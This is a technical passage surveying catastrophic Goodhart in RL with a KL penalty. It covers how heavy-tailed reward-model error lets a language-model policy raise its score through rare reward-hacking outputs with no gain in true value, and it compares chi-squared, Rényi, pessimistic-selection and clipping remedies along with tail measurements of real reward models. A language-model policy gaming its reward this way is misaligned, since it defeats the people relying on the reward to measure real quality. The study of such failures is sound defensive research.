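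For complete outputs, we can multiply the base probability of every output with a reward above t by (c/t)/p, and that of every other output by (1 − c/t)/(1 − p). Outputs with the same reward get the same factor, so the divergence between the two distributions of outputs equals the divergence between the two distributions of rewards, which is as small as before.

Now let w(s) be the average factor over all the ways in which the base model might complete a partial text s. The new policy gives token a after text s the probability

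π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · w(s followed by a) / w(s),

where π₀ is the base policy. When we multiply these probabilities along a whole output, the intermediate values of w cancel, leaving the output's base probability times its own factor. In the worked example, the policy writes almost exactly like the base model unless the text so far has an appreciable chance of ending in one of the extreme outputs. The factor of 10¹⁴ makes even a chance of 10⁻¹⁴ appreciable.

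In text generation, adding a token has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof relies on both properties. An agent in an environment that responds randomly might be unable to produce the reweighted distribution, because it doesn't control the responses.

Theorem 3 also assumes that the policy can assign any next-token probabilities, but a real network might be unable to represent the ones it needs. The theorem therefore requires a rich enough class of policies, unlike the classical generalisation bounds, which limit how rich the class of functions can be.

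### What happens to the true value

The corollary combines the theorems to show that if the score U is heavy-tailed and the true value V is light-tailed, there are policies whose expected score grows without bound while their KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their expected true value approaches a limit no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

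Theorems 1 to 3 and the corollary hold even if the error depends on the true value. Theorems 1 and 3 concern only the distribution of the score, and Theorem 2 applies to the true value however it relates to the score.

The corollary requires the score itself to have a heavy tail, which a heavy-tailed error doesn't guarantee. Suppose the score U is bounded but some outputs are so bad that the true value V has a heavy lower tail. The error X = U − V then has a heavy upper tail, but the penalised optimum still exists for every β.

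"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation produces no gain in the true value, V. In the worked example, the new policy moves only 1 output in 10,000, so if V lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most 0.0001. The result can be worse if extreme outputs are extremely harmful, because a light upper tail limits only the gain in V. If every output with a reward above a million had a true value of −1.5 million, the average of V would fall by about 150.

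If V also has a heavy upper tail, Theorem 2 no longer applies. In a comment on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of the post's authors says that the expected true value could then be anything, because KL divergence puts almost no limit on the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. To predict it, we would need to know the joint distribution of score and true value, and how the policy is chosen.

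The corollary also leaves open what happens at larger divergences. Kwa and colleagues think that under a plain penalty, score and divergence will more likely both grow without limit, so the true value could grow too. If developers instead cap the divergence at d, a sub-Gaussian true value can gain at most σ√(2d). Kwa and colleagues expect the actual gain to be near zero.

The argument uses a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of ordinary answers, the frequency of reward hacking (producing outputs with extremely high error), and its severity. Suppose quality is standard normal under the base policy and training has raised its average by 1. At that point, using more KL divergence to improve quality raises the expected score at a rate of about 1 per nat. In the power-law example, using it to produce rewards above a million raises the score at a rate of about 47,000 per nat. The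 policy can therefore increase its score at the same total KL divergence by giving up quality and hacking more, and the two rates become equal only when the gain in quality has shrunk to about 0.00002. This makes a near-zero gain in quality plausible under a cap on KL divergence but does not prove it, since a real policy may not be able to trade quality for hacking so freely.

Squashing the expected score doesn't help either. Suppose the objective is f(E[U]) minus the divergence, where f is an increasing function with an upper limit, such as a sigmoid. (Kwa and colleagues print a plus sign before the divergence, but their argument requires a minus.) A policy can bring f(E[U]) close to that limit with almost no divergence, so every near-optimal policy has a divergence near zero and a true value at most slightly above the baseline. This argument doesn't apply if each output's reward is squashed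 before averaging, because the rewards are then bounded.

### Theorem 4: light-tailed, independent error

Suppose U = V + X, where V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. Then the expected true value under the optimum P* grows without limit as β goes to zero (Theorem 4).

The theorem also needs X and V to be independent, a condition that its printed statement omits but Kwa and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper. The printed proof has a gap too, because its last step assumes that the limit of E[V] is infinite, which is what it was supposed to show.

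Independence makes a short proof possible. Let p(v) and f(x) be the base densities of V and X. Tilting multiplies their joint density by

e^(λ(v + x)) = e^(λv) · e^(λx),

so the result is p(v)e^(λv) times f(x)e^(λx), up to a constant. V and X stay independent, and V gets exactly the distribution it would have if the reward model made no errors. As λ grows, the average of V under this tilt rises towards its highest possible value, which is infinite if V has no upper bound.

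Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the earlier covariance formula for tilting, where the factor is e^(λU)/Z. If the error is independent, the part of this factor due to X averages out. They also report that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows with the size of the error. Independent error is an exception, because the expected true value at a given β doesn't depend on the size of the error.

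The error still uses up part of the KL budget. Since V and X remain independent, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences due to V and X. If both are standard normal, X accounts for half of the total. A budget of 3.62 nats then raises V by 1.90, compared with 2.69 for a perfect reward. The gain is 71% of what a perfect reward would give, the same share as for best-of-n with normal error.

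When the error is exponential, a much larger share of the proxy's gain can come from error. Suppose the error X is exponential with rate 1 and the true value V is standard normal. Tilting then raises the mean of V by λ and the mean of X by λ/(1 − λ).

| λ = 1/β | Rise in true value | Rise in error | Nats due to V | Nats due to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.41 | 6.7 |
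| 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.49 | 94 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 999 | 0.50 | 992 |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds almost 88 nats of KL divergence but raises the true value by only 0.09. At λ = 1, the average of e^(λX) is infinite and no optimum exists. In general, this happens when 1/β reaches the rate of the exponential tail. As λ approaches 1, the true value under P* approaches 1.0, the same value at which it levels off under a rising threshold for the same V and X.

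The exponential distribution is light-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition, so it is a counterexample to Theorem 4, even if independence is also assumed. The theorem holds if the averages of e^(λX) and e^(λV) are finite for every λ, as they are for normal distributions.

Without independence, the factorisation fails, and tilting multiplies the base density of V by both e^(λv) and the average of e^(λX) among outputs with V = v. True values with a wide spread of errors therefore get extra weight, even if those errors average zero. In the earlier example, where only true values between −3 and −1 have any error (normal, with variance 4), the second factor is e^(2λ²) for those values and 1 for all others.

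| λ = 1/β | KL divergence (nats) | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.9 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 20 | −1.2 |

All the tails here are light, and the optimum exists for every β. A strong penalty keeps the policy where the score is useful, but a weak one lets it fall below baseline. If real reward models violate independence, as Kwa and colleagues suspect, we could not rely on Theorem 4 even if the error were light-tailed.

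### Existing policies, found policies and finite outputs

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues describe them as one of many families of high-scoring policies. Whether training reaches them depends on the training dynamics. Theorem 4 describes the exact optimum, so applying it to a trained network also requires assuming that training converges to that optimum.

If training did find such a policy, sampling its outputs might not reveal it. In the worked example, 1,000 sampled outputs have about a 90% chance of containing none of the extreme ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* at first called detection impossible, but changed this to difficult after a commenter objected that training would have to encounter some of the extreme rewards to learn from them, and that they would stand out as outliers.

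Sampling from the base model can also miss the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the gain at the optimum from base-model outputs alone, and their proof that the estimate converges assumes that Z is finite. But any finite sample gives a finite estimate of Z, even when Z is infinite. For the power law with β = 1,000, 10,000 draws would typically have a maximum of around 25, and the estimated gain would be only about 0.0007. There would appear to be an optimum close to the base model, although none exists.

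For a language model with a limited output length, one does exist, because the reward has a maximum and so Z is finite for every β. But a very high maximum gives little protection. If we cut off the power law at 2 million, the same construction with t = 10⁶ still raises the mean by about 129 at a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. Mroueh's bound for a reward between −B and B is B√(2·KL), which for B = 2 million allows a rise of about 158,000 at that divergence.

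Whether a KL penalty can contain a reward depends on how large the reward is compared with how improbable the output is. Kwa and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B-chat as the base model and Starling 7B-alpha as the reward model. Their search for high-reward token sequences found one with a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. It would raise the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the sign of Llama's average reward, which the paper reports inconsistently. Keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs would produce the same divergence, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that it would raise the average reward far more. Adding the found sequence at that frequency would increase the reward minus the KL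 penalty only if the penalty's weight, β, were below about 0.002, whereas the power-law construction increases it for any β up to about 48,000.

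## Which other limits on optimisation still hold under heavy tails?

A KL penalty does not limit a heavy-tailed reward because multiplying a rare output's probability by a huge factor hardly changes the KL divergence. Other measures of selection increase much more when a probability is multiplied by a huge factor. Constraining some of these measures limits how far a heavy-tailed score can rise, and constraining one of them also limits how far true value can fall.

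### Measuring the choice instead of the options

Classical learning theory bounds overfitting by the richness of the class a learner chooses from. Russo and Zou instead measured how much the choice depends on the data. Suppose we have n scores with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and we pick one by any rule. In the form that Zhang and colleagues restate, their bound is

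average picked score ≤ σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the scores and the choice. This is the KL divergence between their actual joint distribution and one in which the choice ignores the scores. A random pick has I = 0, so the bound is zero. Picking the highest of 100 independent scores has I = log 100, or 4.61 nats, and the bound is 3.03σ. For normal scores the true average is 2.51σ.

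Xu and Raginsky (2017) used mutual information to bound the generalisation error of learning algorithms. With m independent training examples, the training error of any fixed set of weights fluctuates by about σ/√m. The average gap between test and training error is therefore at most σ√(2I/m), where I is now the mutual information between the training data and the final weights. For right-or-wrong classification, σ is at most 1/2, so a network whose weights contain 500 nats of information about its 50,000 training examples has an average gap of at most about 0.07.

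This bound doesn't involve a class of functions, so it needs no capacity assumption. In the random-label experiment, the weights fit 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels and therefore determine all of them, so I is at least 50,000 × log 10, about 115,000 nats. The bound is then above 1 and places no limit on the gap, which is the right result because the actual gap was about 0.90.

However, the mutual information I can be infinite when the weights are continuous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rule that picks a point on a circle after seeing two random numbers. One time in 20 it picks exactly the point with the highest value, and otherwise it picks at random. The average picked value is 0.18, but the mutual information is infinite. A version of the bound that uses information measured at successively finer resolutions gives 71.9, and a bound based on the size of the whole circle gives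 832, both finite but far above the actual average.

Heavy tails cause a different problem. The proof of Russo and Zou's bound uses the same inequality as the light-tail guarantee for KL. For every s > 0,

average picked score ≤ ( I + log M(s) ) / s,

where M(s), the moment generating function, is the average of e^(s × score) when the choice ignores the scores. For normal scores the best s gives σ√(2I), but for heavy-tailed scores M(s) is infinite for every s > 0, and so is the right-hand side. A better proof would not help. The selector described earlier, which picks the largest of n draws with probability 1/log n, has an average that grows without limit while I stays below 1 nat.

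### A limit that needs only a finite variance

Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies a candidate's probability, and let μ be the average score under the base distribution Q. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of w from one, χ²(P‖Q) = E_Q[(w − 1)²]. Then

E_P[U] − E_Q[U] = E_Q[(w − 1)(U − μ)] ≤ √( χ²(P‖Q) · Var(U) ).

The equality holds because w averages one under Q, and the inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The bound requires only that the score have finite variance. It limits decreases as well as increases, and it also applies to the true value V and the error X.

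The KL construction for the power-law reward, P(U > x) = x^(−3), multiplied a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by 10¹⁴ with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. But its chi-squared divergence is about (10¹⁴)² × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10¹⁰. It raises the average reward by about 150, and any policy that does so must have a chi-squared divergence of at least about 515,000.

A chi-squared penalty therefore bounds the objective where a KL penalty does not. The average score minus (β/2)·χ² is at most μ + Var(U)/(2β), which is finite for every β.

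Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 49 for n = 100. For the power-law reward, this limits the rise to 6.1, and the actual rise is 4.8.

If the reward U has infinite variance, chi-squared fails in the same way as KL. For example, when P(U > x) = x^(−1.5), raising the probability of rewards above t to c/t adds at least about c to the mean, but the chi-squared divergence is only about c²/√t, which goes to zero as t grows.

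### Heavier tails need a higher order

The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 extends the idea to other powers of w:

D_α(P‖Q) = log E_Q[w^α] / (α − 1).

It approaches KL as α falls to 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

E_P[U] − E_Q[U] ≤ exp( D_α·(α − 1)/α ) · ( E_Q|U − μ|^k )^(1/k), with k = α/(α − 1).

The k-th moment of the score must be finite. For α = 2 this is the second moment, and for α = 3 it is the moment of order 1.5. As α approaches 1, the order of the required moment grows without bound, which is consistent with KL needing exponential moments. The x^(−3) reward has finite moments below order 3, so it meets the condition for any α above 1.5, whereas the x^(−1.5) reward needs α above 3.

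Under Hölder's bound the permitted rise is exponential in the divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove a slower rate for sub-Weibull scores, whose tails satisfy

P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some scale K. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Power laws fall more slowly than this for every θ, and so does the log-normal, so the theorem excludes both. For the scores it covers, the rise in the average is at most

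C·( 2^(1/θ)·(D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C measures the spread of the scores and c depends on α and θ.

The theorem is informative only for large divergences. For the tail exp(−√x) and α = 2, its constants allow a rise of more than 1,300 even when the policy is still the base model. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit is zero in that case and stays tighter than the theorem's until D₂ reaches about 16.

For best-of-n, D_α is at most log n, so the winner's average score grows no faster than order (log n)^(1/θ). For the tail exp(−√x), where θ is 1/2, that average is 29 at n = 100, 97 at n = 10,000 and 209 at n = 1,000,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for sub-Weibull rewards.

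That conclusion applies to the score, not to true value. Suppose V is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the independent error exceeds x with probability exp(−√x). Among candidates that score at least 1, 73% have V = 1. Among those that score at least 25, the top 0.7%, only 52.5% do. As the threshold rises, this share falls towards the 50% baseline. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows, even though the score stays within its bound.

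The theorem also requires a cap on the divergence, and a penalty on the divergence can't replace it. Under the tail exp(−√x), the average score under best-of-n minus 10·D_α is at least 5 at n = 10,000, 71 at a million and 248 at a billion. This difference keeps growing with n, and a larger coefficient only delays the growth. A Rényi penalty therefore fails for heavy-tailed sub-Weibull rewards, even though a Rényi cap works. The chi-squared penalty still works because it is proportional to e^(D₂) − 1 rather than to D₂.

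### A contained score and a useless one

Under a cap on D_α, Zhang and colleagues show that the policy with the highest average score multiplies each output's base probability by an amount proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for U above t, and by zero for U below t.

The cap determines t, unless it is loose enough to let the policy produce only outputs with the maximum score. Extreme rewards are limited because the weight grows as a power of the score, rather than exponentially as in the KL optimum. The paper attributes this limit to the truncation, but the truncation removes low-scoring outputs.

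When α = 2, the weight is linear above t, so the effect on true value is easy to compute. Suppose V is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the independent error follows the x^(−3) power law.

| Chi-squared cap | Average score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.82 |
| 6.7 | 4.4 | 0.80 |
| 3,400 | 29 | 0.55 |
| 3.9 million | 299 | 0.505 |

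The score stays within its limit in every row, but true value peaks at a cap of about 3 and then falls back to where it started. If the score carried no information about V, the score column could look much the same while the last column stayed at 0.50. A limit on the proxy's rise bounds the apparent gain, but we can't tell from it how much of that gain is real.

### Rényi penalties in training

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by training language models. In the first experiment, the policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model already trained to follow instructions. They used a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters to supply the training reward and a stronger one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, to estimate true value. To make the reward heavy-tailed, they replaced each score r by sign(r)·|r|^κ, with κ equal to 1, 6, 8 or 10. This preserves the scores' order but stretches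 large ones. If the original scores have normal-like tails, the new ones are sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ.

They trained for up to 1,500 steps with a penalty coefficient of 1 and orders α from 1 (KL) to 10. Every 10 steps they evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts. With KL and κ above 1, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. They report these results as curves, without final scores.

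A difference in penalty strength could explain the contrast more simply than the tails could. For a given policy, D_α never falls as α increases, so a coefficient of 1 penalises at least as much at order 2 as at order 1. A KL run with a larger coefficient might also have avoided the collapse. The experiments used a penalty rather than a cap, so the theorem about caps does not explain their success.

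The evidence that the rewards had heavy upper tails is also weaker than it looks. For κ = 8, Zhang and colleagues report that the average of e^(t × reward) at t = −0.4 rose from 1.80 to 5.77 million under KL. Because t is negative, very low rewards dominate this average, whereas the KL failure depends on very high ones. Their plots compare both tails with a normal distribution, but these averages describe only the lower tail.

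They repeated the test with a different source of heavy tails, adding random Weibull noise with mean zero and shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5. The curves were again stable, but the test covered only orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages out for every answer, so a policy cannot raise its expected reward by seeking out noise, although it could do so by exploiting a reward model's persistent mistakes.

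The second training experiment used such mistakes. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to produce strings that a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored highly even when they were not meaningful text. Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts with eight samples each and compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, again with a coefficient of 1. A third reward model scored the text without influencing training. The target score kept rising under KL, while the third model's score rose and then fell. Under both Rényi penalties, the two scores rose together and the third model's score levelled off. Order 4 reduced the upper tail of the target scores most.

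This is more relevant to real reward models, because the extreme rewards came from a model's own errors. But the penalties' unequal strength is still a problem. The stand-in for true value also scored each answer without its prompt, so it could not measure whether the answer addressed the question.

### From error at baseline to error after selection

To say something about true value, we need an assumption about the error. Let ε² be the average squared error, E_Q[(U − V)²], under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, a policy P has an average absolute error of at most

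√( C·ε² ), where C = E_Q[w²] = 1 + χ²(P‖Q).

The coverage coefficient C is the average of w over the outputs of P. It is small if P mostly produces outputs that the base policy also produces reasonably often. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on an inequality of this kind. Accuracy measured on the base policy's outputs carries over better to a new policy when chi-squared is smaller.

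It also gives a floor for true value. Suppose a policy's average score minus (β/2)·χ² is at least as high as the base policy's. Its score has then risen by at least (β/2)·χ², and its error by at most √(χ²·Var(X)). Subtracting the second from the first and taking the worst case over χ²,

E_P[V] ≥ E_Q[V] − Var(X)/(2β).

The error can have a power-law tail and depend on V in any way, as long as its variance is finite. The policy need not be optimal, so the result does not assume convergence. But the floor lies below the baseline, so it limits harm without guaranteeing improvement.

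### Pessimistic selection among sampled answers

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to choosing among a fixed model's answers. It takes the reward model as given, with error ε for the prompt in question, and assumes no policy class. Scores and true values lie between 0 and R_max. The paper compares the selected answer with what a better policy, the comparator, would produce.

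No method can do well if the comparator's coverage is poor. For any selection method and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a case in which the shortfall is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). Best-of-n generally does worse than this. Up to constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

R_max·C/n + √n·ε.

The first term is the risk that none of the n answers is as good as the comparator's. The second is the error on the winning answer, since E_Q[w²] for best-of-n is n²/(2n − 1), which is at most n. Raising n shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. At the best n, the shortfall scales as ε^(2/3) instead of ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot improve on this rate in general. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

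Best-of-n matches the better rate under uniform coverage, which requires that the comparator multiply no answer's probability by more than a moderate factor. The largest factor can be exponentially larger than the average factor C.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the optimum of a chi-squared penalty without training anything:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and find the λ for which max(0, (U − λ)/β) averages one.
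2. Draw fresh answers one by one and accept each with probability proportional to max(0, (U − λ)/β).
3. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random draw if N attempts fail.

The shortfall is at most √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β, up to constants, for every sufficiently large N. With the right β, this bound matches the lower bound's rate. Extra draws only make the sampling more accurate, because β alone sets the strength of selection.

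When the earlier reward model, whose top 1% of answers are worthless, scores each answer by its rank, best-of-n peaks at an expected true value of 0.81 and then collapses. Pessimistic selection with β = 0.03 approaches 0.84 as N grows. With β = 0.0002 it approaches 0.25, well below the 0.49 expected from taking the first answer. The method therefore removes the danger of drawing too many answers, but it still requires choosing β, and the best choice depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

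On GSM8K with an OpenAssistant reward model, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's accuracy did not fall. The theory is less useful when scores are effectively heavy-tailed. It requires at least on the order of R_max/β draws, which is a large number if the reward model occasionally gives enormous scores.

### The same penalty with a class of policies

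The earlier work by Huang and colleagues modifies a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a KL penalty built into its loss. The modified method, χPO, replaces log w in that loss with w + log w, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

A simplified version of their example shows how the penalties differ. A base model gives answer A half the time, answers B and C one time in 2,000 each, and other answers the rest of the time. A is worth 0.5, B is worth 1, and all other answers, including C, are worth 0. The preference data happen to include neither B nor C, and the learned reward model wrongly gives C a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

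With β = 0.05, the optimum under a KL penalty produces C 96% of the time, and expected true value falls from 0.25 to 0.02. Under the penalty (β/2)·χ² with the same β, the optimum produces C only 0.6% of the time, and expected true value is 0.50. Raising β to 0.145 gives the KL optimum an expected true value of 0.47, so Huang and colleagues' claim that no β makes DPO competitive in this example is too strong. They extend the failure to every β with a more elaborate construction.

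Their guarantee for χPO is that, with high probability and a suitable β, the shortfall against a comparator with coverage C is at most of order

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C·log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, δ is the allowed probability of failure, V_max bounds the rewards that the policies imply, and |Π| is the size of Π, the class of policies the network can represent. This class must contain the optimal regularised policy, and training must find the maximum of the χPO objective over Π.

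So this theorem needs a capacity assumption and a convergence assumption. Huang and colleagues remark that standard uniform convergence arguments extend it to infinite classes, but those arguments are in doubt for deep networks. The √(C·ε²) inequality doesn't need them, because it takes the reward model's error as given. The factor e^(2R_max) is also very large, about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5.

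They compared the two methods by using each to train Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, to summarise forum posts. They then measured how often GPT-4o preferred the summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
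| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting in the table, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that a weak penalty or prolonged training does much less damage, though its 48.0% after four passes still shows some. These figures are closer to a measurement of true value than another reward model's scores, but they do not test heavy tails.

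### Clipping the reward

A cruder way to remove a heavy upper tail is to replace every score above some level c with c. The clipped score has a maximum, so a KL-penalised optimum exists for every β. Clipping also limits the total amount of selection, because all outputs that score at least c get the same clipped score. Expected true value approaches E[V | U ≥ c] as n grows in best-of-n with random tie-breaking, or as β falls to zero under the KL optimum. In both cases, the KL divergence never exceeds log(1/P(U ≥ c)).

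Clipping can be very effective when the heavy tail comes from the error. In the earlier example where V is 0 or 1 and the independent error follows a power law, clipping at 2 keeps expected true value at 0.89 under unlimited selection, using at most 0.58 nats. Clipping at 10 keeps expected true value at only 0.58.

When true value itself has a heavy tail, clipping the score prevents us from picking out the best candidates. Suppose the score is perfect and V follows the x^(−3) power law. The best of 10,000 candidates then has a true value of 29 on average. If we clip the score at 5, all candidates above 5 tie, so we choose among them at random and the winner's true value averages 7.5. A chi-squared or Rényi cap has a similar drawback, because the inequality that limits the rise of X also limits the rise of V.

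We cannot tell from the scores alone whether a heavy tail comes from V or from X. Choosing c sensibly therefore requires measuring the true value of candidates that score above c.

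## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Experiments that deliberately stretch scores show what heavy tails would do, but not whether real reward models have them. Few researchers have tested whether they do, and most of those measured the score U, not the error X. In samples of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of outputs, the scores mostly look light-tailed.

### The tail of the score and the tail of the error

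We could answer this question for one prompt by drawing many outputs from the base model, measuring the score U and the true value V of each, and looking at the largest values of the error X = U − V. Scores are easy to get, but a person or an answer checker has to rate the true value of every output on the same scale as the score. Most studies therefore measure only U and draw conclusions about X from it.

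If the true value V has a lower limit, a light upper tail in the score U implies a light upper tail in the error X = U − V. This is because X is at most U + B when V is never below −B. On a maths problem where V is 0 or 1, the error lies between U − 1 and U, so the two upper tails are heavy or light together. The inference from U to X also holds if the error is independent of V, because a heavy-tailed error would then make U heavy-tailed.

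Without either condition, the score can be light-tailed while the error is not, as in the earlier example of a bounded score and extremely bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that U could be light-tailed even when V and X are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual. A heavy-tailed score does not imply a heavy-tailed error either. For example, an agent that trades stocks for profit has a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

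U is the right quantity to measure when testing whether the KL penalty fails, but the return to baseline under independent error depends on the tail of X.

### Reading a tail from a sample

The Hill estimator measures how far the k highest scores lie above the next one, on a logarithmic scale:

H = (1/k) · Σ log( x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎ ), summed over i = 1, …, k,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score. If the upper tail follows a power law x^(−a), H estimates 1/a, with a standard error of about H/√k. The table gives typical values for the six highest of 1,000 draws, taking the i-th highest to be the level that a draw exceeds with probability i/1,000.

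| Rank | Power law, x^(−3) | Exponential | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 6.91 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 7.94 | 6.21 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 6.93 | 5.81 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 6.30 | 5.52 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 5.85 | 5.30 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 5.50 | 5.12 | 2.51 |
| H with k = 5 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The power-law estimate has a standard error of 0.12, so any exponent between about 2.5 and 6.5 is within one standard error. The normal sample also gives a positive H, so a single estimate cannot establish a heavy tail. Statisticians therefore plot H against k and look for a stretch where it levels off. For this power law, H averages 1/3 for every k. For a normal distribution, it falls from about 0.21 with the top 5% of scores to about 0.11 with the top 0.5%. But H also falls for a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, from 0.42 to 0.32 over the same range, so a plot that never levels off is evidence against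 a power law but not against every heavy tail.

The estimate also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 10 to every score in the power-law column lowers H from 0.28 to 0.11, almost the value for the normal column. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores changes neither the best-of-n winner nor the KL-penalised optimum, so an H calculated from raw rewards is hard to interpret.

A quantile plot, or Q-Q plot, avoids this problem. It pairs each sorted score with the score of the same rank in a reference distribution, and the points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. If we plot the power-law column against the exponential one, the slope rises from 2.1 between ranks 6 and 3 to 2.8 between ranks 3 and 1. For the normal column, it falls from 0.34 to 0.31. An upward bend at the right-hand end therefore suggests a tail heavier than exponential, but the bend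 depends on the few highest scores, which vary most from sample to sample.

Another method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is 1/a for a power-law tail x^(−a), zero for an exponential and negative for a distribution with a maximum. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of ξ as (1 + ξ)/√m for m scores above the threshold. To distinguish ξ = 0.2, the value for an x^(−5) tail, from zero by two standard errors, we need 144 such scores, or 14,400 draws if the threshold is the top 1%. The paper proposes a series of checks for tail estimates and shows on textbook examples that each catches a different kind of false positive.

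### What a sample cannot reach

None of these methods can detect a change in the tail beyond the sample. In 30,000 draws, an event with probability 1 in 30,000 has a 37% chance of not occurring, and one with probability 1 in 10,000 still has a 5% chance. Any conclusion about events rarer than 1 in 10,000 is therefore an extrapolation.

This may not matter for best-of-n with a few hundred draws, because selection seldom reaches such rare outputs. It matters much more under a KL penalty, where the penalty for using a rare output grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A sample of 30,000 shows how the reward model scores outputs up to about log 30,000 ≈ 10 nats from typical, but a policy can move much further than that on a small fraction of its outputs.

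Conversely, a heavy tail can have no visible effect at the number of draws people use. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with a uniform true value and independent Student t errors, whose tails are power laws with an exponent equal to the degrees of freedom. With exponents from 2.5 to 6, the winner's true value had peaked and fallen by 512 draws at all six correlations tested. With an exponent of 30, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it eventually returns to baseline.

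### The first measurements

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models in 2024, one from the OpenAssistant project based on Pythia-1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | What it scored | What the plots show |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B-based | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Heavier than normal, with a slight right skew. H is around 0.20 at high scores but fluctuates, and the exponential Q-Q plot has an outlier |
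| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat, up to 133 tokens long | Approximately normal, with a left skew. H never levels off, and the exponential Q-Q plot bends downwards |

They call the second case ambiguous. If H settled at 0.20, the tail would follow x^(−5), which is heavy, but a normal distribution also gives H values around 0.2 at moderately high thresholds. They give more weight to the third case because a chat model is a more reasonable base policy than random tokens, and conclude that these reward models appear to be light-tailed.

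The third sample still differs from the distribution we need because each output began with five random tokens instead of a user's question, and the analysis pools outputs from many different beginnings. If only 1 beginning in 1,000 led to heavy-tailed scores, about 16 of the 16,000 outputs would come from such beginnings. Nobody judged the outputs' true value, so drawing conclusions about the errors from the scores depends on the argument about lower limits or independence.

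Because sampling rarely produces extreme scores, they also searched for them directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a technique for finding text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. The method repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the reward, and they ran it for 1,000 rounds on sequences of 133 tokens. The best sequence it found is the one described earlier. Producing that sequence in 1% of outputs takes about 13 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03.

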